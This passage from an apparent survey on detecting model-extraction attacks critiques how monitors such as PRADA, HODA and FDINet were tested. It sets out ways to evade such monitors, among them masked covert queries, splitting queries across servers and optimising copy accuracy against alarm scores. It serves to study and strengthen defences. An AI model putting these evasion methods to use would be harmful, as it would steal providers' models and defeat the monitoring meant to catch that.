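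An attacker could in principle mask the random numbers that go into an image generator instead of the images. This would work only if the generator's pictures matched honest traffic and the victim's answers were a simple function of those numbers. There is no particular reason to expect a real classifier's answers to be such a simple function. Anand and colleagues say the field "has not seen much progress in terms of new algorithms" and suggest that the need for hardness assumptions and the strict definition may explain this.

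Canetti and Karchmer consider covert learning trivial when random examples are enough, because the attacker can send ordinary queries and has nothing to hide. For neural networks, this case matters more than the theorem. A provider that trained a network on labelled examples has already shown that random examples are enough to learn the task at least as well as that network did. An attacker with enough similar inputs can repeat the training with the victim's answers as labels, as Shafran and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Without any cryptography, attacks that use natural data close to the victim's domain therefore approach the limit of what a monitor can catch.

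A monitor can still protect behaviour that ordinary inputs rarely reveal. If one honest prompt in 100,000 exercises a particular skill, an attacker whose queries must follow the same distribution as honest traffic would need about 5 billion queries to collect 50,000 answers that demonstrate the skill.

The theorem also says little about cost, because "efficient" allows any fixed power of n. The noisy-parity attack gives an idea of how much the disguise can add. These estimates allow a 1% chance of getting any bit of k wrong:

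| Input bits | Undisguised queries | Queries with masks | Query multiplier | Masks in which e is all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,300 | 21 million | about 16,000 | about 280 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 140 million | about 16,000 | almost certainly none |

The multiplier is far higher than any in the published tests of cover queries, although a better design might reduce it. The last column shows why a proof about large n may not protect an attack on a small model. When e is all zeros, a monitor that knows which queries belong together can solve for s by ordinary algebra. A solution with unusually few ones would reveal the attack.

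Trees require even more queries. If the constants in Canetti and Karchmer's query formula are all 1, finding every parity with a correlation of at least 0.1 would take about 3 trillion queries for a model with 100 input bits. A corrected algorithm might need more or fewer.

### Evidence other than the queries

The theorem compares the attacker with an honest client who sends the same number of queries. If no real customer sends 140 million queries, a provider can stop the attack by capping the number of queries, without inspecting their contents. The theorem also doesn't cover payment details, account metadata or links between accounts, because the masks hide only what the queries contain.

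A provider can also change its answers, as Cheng and colleagues do. *Model Privacy* (2025) offers a general framework for analysing such attacks and defences, including the trade-off between a model's usefulness and its protection.

Random errors would be especially damaging to the noisy-parity attack because each decoded bit combines about √n answers. With 1,000 input bits, flipping an extra 5% of answers would multiply the number of masked queries needed by about 470. An undisguised attacker could compensate by repeating queries a few more times. Honest customers would also get the wrong answers, which is a serious drawback in a defense against an attack that no one has reported seeing in practice.

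*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) proposes making users do some computation to get answers. If the provider sets the amount by how suspicious the queries look, an attacker who imitates ordinary traffic will do only as much computation per query as an honest user. Increasing the amount with the number of queries would work better against this kind of attack.

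### Splitting the queries between observers

An attacker who can divide the queries among several servers doesn't need the LPN assumption. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) uses this approach, but it limits what an observer can learn only if the observer lacks at least one server's record.

With two servers and a parity function, the attacker picks a random string x, sends x to one server and x ⊕ uᵢ to the other, and adds the two answers. The result is kᵢ if neither answer is wrong. Each server sees only a uniformly random string, so no amount of computing power can reveal the attack from one server's record. With g servers, the attacker sends random strings to all but one of them, and sends the last server

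$$x_g=x_1\oplus\cdots\oplus x_{g-1}\oplus u_i$$

Taken together, any g − 1 of these strings are completely random. Holmgren and Jawale use this idea to learn any Fourier-sparse function, meaning a weighted sum of a few parities. As in the tree result, they measure the copy's accuracy on uniformly random inputs.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of servers. If the victim's answers have correlation τ with the parity the attacker wants, the combined signal from g servers is about τ^g, and measuring it takes roughly 1/τ^(2g) repetitions. With τ = 0.5, that is 16 repetitions for two servers and 1,024 for five.

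The servers could be several providers that host the same model, or accounts that one provider monitors separately. If the model ordinarily receives uniformly random inputs, a monitor that judges each account alone could not detect the attack. In the two-server case, a provider that pooled both servers' records would see pairs of long strings that differ in a single bit, which almost never happens by chance.

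## How far can the published tests be trusted?

Every published detection rate depends on a simulated attacker and every false positive rate on simulated honest customers, and the people who built the monitor usually designed both simulations.

### Who plays the attacker

The developers of five monitors each tried one or two kinds of adaptive attack on their own work:

| Monitor | Adaptive attacks its developers tried | Did they measure the disguised copy? |
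|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Cover queries at calculated distances; cover images made with random noise | No |
| VarDetect | Attack queries spaced out among ordinary ones; images altered to look ordinary to the encoder | No |
| HODA | Ordinary images mixed in, from a stock of 1,000 | No |
| FDINet | Ordinary images mixed in; images altered to resemble training images | No |
| MMD on text | Two ways of choosing ordinary-looking queries, on one task | Yes |

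These developers may have been careful, but they had little reason to keep improving an attack that had already failed. Someone who wanted to break the monitor would change the method and try again. Pal and colleagues tried five step sizes against VarDetect's encoder, but used the same method and target each time, so their failures are closer to one failed attack than to five. If the sign error in their printed formula was also in the code, the results might not have revealed it, because a broken attack and a strong monitor both produce alarms.

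To help determine whether an attack is faulty, testers can run it with no limit on how much it changes each query. It should then be able to turn any query into an ordinary image, so if it fails, the attack is probably faulty.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues argue, without testing it, that an attacker who lacks ordinary images can't tell which queries HODA will count as hard, because that depends on the victim model. But their paper cites research showing that different networks learn images in a similar order. An attacker's own network might therefore give a fair estimate of hardness, and a thorough test of HODA would include an attacker who uses one this way.

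Some simulated attacks made poor copies even without a monitor. When Yao and colleagues used natural photographs to copy a traffic-sign classifier, the copy reached only 34.26% accuracy. They say they counted an answer as right if any of the copy's three best guesses was correct. That can't be how they scored the face classifier in the same test, because it had only two labels and three guesses would always include the right one, yet they report accuracies as low as 42.84%. Even if the figures measure something else, detecting an attack that barely works is weak evidence that a monitor would catch a capable attacker.

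Rival developers have also tested some of these monitors, but they have an incentive to show that the monitors fail. Yao and colleagues report that PRADA detected nothing in batches of 50 queries. PRADA doesn't compute its score until it has more than 100 distances, so it could not have raised an alarm if each batch was treated as a new account. Their batches of 500 are a fairer test.

### What a stronger test would measure

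An attacker wants a good copy and no alarm, so a strong test would pursue both at once. One way to write the goal is

$$\max_{Q}\;A(Q)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;s(Q)-\delta\big)$$

Here Q is the set of queries, A(Q) is the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers, s(Q) is the monitor's highest score during the attack, and δ is the threshold. The constant λ sets the penalty for exceeding the threshold. With a small λ the attacker mostly ignores the monitor, and with a large one the attacker accepts almost any loss of accuracy in the copy to avoid the alarm. Repeating the test with several values of λ would give a curve of accuracy against detection rate.

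The attacks that altered images to evade VarDetect and FDINet tried only to make queries look ordinary, and a query that looks ordinary can still be useless for training the copy. The "regularized" attack on the text monitor came closer to the combined goal of queries that look ordinary and help train the copy, because Liu and colleagues added a penalty for the monitor's score to an existing method of choosing useful queries.

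Testers should also try several optimisation methods and judge the monitor by the best copy that any of them produces. For a given detection rate β, the real cost of the disguise is

$$C(\beta)=A_{\text{free}}-\max_{Q:\,\Pr(\text{alarm})\le\beta}A(Q)$$

where A_free is the accuracy of the best copy that an attacker could make if there were no monitor. A test finds some set of queries that meets the limit, not necessarily the best one. Apart from measurement error, the accuracy lost in a test is therefore the most that the disguise needs to cost, provided the undisguised attack was itself a strong one. In the film-review test, another method might have lowered detection by the same amount while losing fewer than nine percentage points.

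The same applies to query counts. Yao and colleagues' simulated attacker evaded FDINet with the number of queries they report, so their figures show how many are enough. A better attacker might need fewer, although the paper calls the figures an estimated lower bound on the number needed.

A useful paper would give the detection rate and the copy's accuracy for the same disguised queries. It would also give the accuracy of two other copies, one from the undisguised attack and one trained only on the attacker's ordinary data. Without that last figure, readers can't tell whether the extraction queries made the copy more accurate.

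A similar problem arose with monitors that detect attempts to find adversarial examples. Several looked strong in early tests, but later adaptive attacks evaded them. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) reply in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that such attacks needed so much distortion to evade a stricter monitor that they no longer served their purpose. However, this evidence comes from the monitor's developers, who tested it on 20 images from each of two collections. The equivalent argument for extraction would be that a disguised attack produces a useless copy, and only the text study measured whether it does.

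### Who plays the honest user

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest customers of the CIFAR-10 classifier by drawing 100 images for each at random from the same 6,000 photographs, 60% of the test set. Each photograph therefore appears about 167 times. The resulting false positive rate doesn't measure how much customers differ, because the simulated customers differ only as random samples from one collection do. They also tried honest customers with pictures from another collection, STL-10, and call HODA's performance there "decent".

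Reuse is also likely in the text study. Liu and colleagues held back a fifth of the honest data for testing, which is about 20,000 questions, since SQuAD has a little over 100,000. The 50 honest windows of 1,500 queries drawn from that fifth need 75,000 queries, so each question would appear between three and four times on average. Windows that share so many questions will have similar scores.

Juuti and colleagues simulated more varied customers, but only 15 for each classifier. Five sent images of the kind the classifier was built for, five sent similar images from another source, and five sent random pixels. PRADA raised no false alarms on the 15 customers of the digit classifier. A monitor that wrongly flagged 18% of such customers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 15.

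The PRADA tests included only one legitimate customer whose queries followed a pattern, a car that photographs road signs as it approaches them. The simulation used 207 sequences of 30 photographs each and was run five times, with the sequences in a different order each time. These sequences caused the many false alarms at PRADA's strict threshold, while the same kind of photographs caused few when they arrived in random order. Drawing test images independently would have hidden the problem, because it breaks up the runs of similar pictures.

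Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in Blacklight, an earlier monitor that detects adversarial attacks by flagging queries that resemble previous ones. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged at least 96% of sequences of ordinary camera stills. Tuning the settings removed those false alarms but cut attack detection from 100% to 53% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet.

Habits have this effect because they add a kind of variation that random draws leave out. FDINet's threshold τ is three standard deviations above the average score on a validation set. With real customers, the same rule would give

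$$\tau=\mu+3\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_c^2}$$

where μ is the average honest score, σ_s is the variation due to chance in each sample, and σ_c is the variation between customers. A simulation that draws every customer's queries from the same source makes σ_c zero. If customers actually vary twice as much as samples do, the threshold has to be √5, or about 2.2, times as far above the average. For a monitor that counts hostile votes, the attack share that can hide grows by the same factor, so the attacker needs less than half as many queries in total.

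In VarDetect's clothing results, a monitor with a threshold of 0.25 flags honest customers who send images of unfamiliar kinds of clothing. An attacker needs a multiplier between 6.67 and 20 at that threshold. At 0.5 the monitor accepts those customers, but the multiplier halves to between about 3.3 and 10 if the score falls in proportion to the attack share. A provider therefore has to give up some resistance to imitation to accept unusual customers.

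Some simplifications favour the attacker. In the HODA test, the attacker's ordinary images came from the same pool as the honest customers' images, so they were better cover than a real attacker could expect to find. Juuti et al. and Yao et al. gave their attackers the monitor's exact threshold.

### Conditions missing from the tests

None of these five studies measured the copying of a large current model. The four image monitors protected small classifiers, and the text study measured copies only of a film-review classifier. A single answer from a large language model can contain pages of reasoning, so an attacker may need relatively few answers. In the later benchmark from the same group as the text study, each extraction used 1,000 queries, fewer than the 1,500 in a single window of the main text tests.

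Real API customers' queries would probably look different from the honest queries in these tests, because many customers run programs that send the same template thousands of times with different contents. In the Model Leeching test of the text monitor, only the attacker's questions came inside a fixed template, so the monitor may have detected the template rather than the extraction attempt. If so, it might also flag an honest developer whose software uses a template. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover the full range of production traffic, including multi-turn conversations and queries that involve tools.

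They also warn that honest traffic may drift until a fixed reference set or threshold is out of date. Their tests can't measure this, because they split each set of honest queries into reference and test parts without separating earlier queries from later ones. A better design sets the threshold on earlier traffic and counts false alarms on later traffic. Khilar did this with chat logs and found far more false alarms than intended.

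The tests also leave out what an attacker learns from being blocked. When Pal and colleagues measured the copies made by blocked attackers, they ended each attack when the alarm was raised. A real attacker might open another account and try something different. Being able to try again could matter a great deal for HODA, whose simulated attacker didn't know what a normal histogram looked like, but would matter less in a test where the attacker already knows the threshold.

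To make its response harder to notice, a provider could return the victim model's second or third most likely label instead of blocking the account, as Juuti and colleagues suggest. But an honest customer who set off a false alarm would then get wrong answers without knowing why. A full test would count how many accounts an attacker loses before one succeeds and measure how the monitor's response affects honest customers.

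### A checklist for claims that a monitor resists imitation

- Did anyone other than the monitor's developers try to evade it?
- Did the attacker try to make a good copy and avoid the alarm at the same time, using more than one method?
- Does the attack succeed when the tester removes all limits on it?
- Does the study give both the detection rate and the copy's accuracy for the same disguised queries?
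- Do the detection rate and the false positive rate come from the same threshold, and do they count windows or whole accounts?
- How many different honest customers did the test include, and did any of them send repetitive, templated or unfamiliar queries?
- Did the false alarms come from later traffic than the data that set the threshold?
- Did the test use a model and an attack of realistic size, and could the attacker try again after a block?
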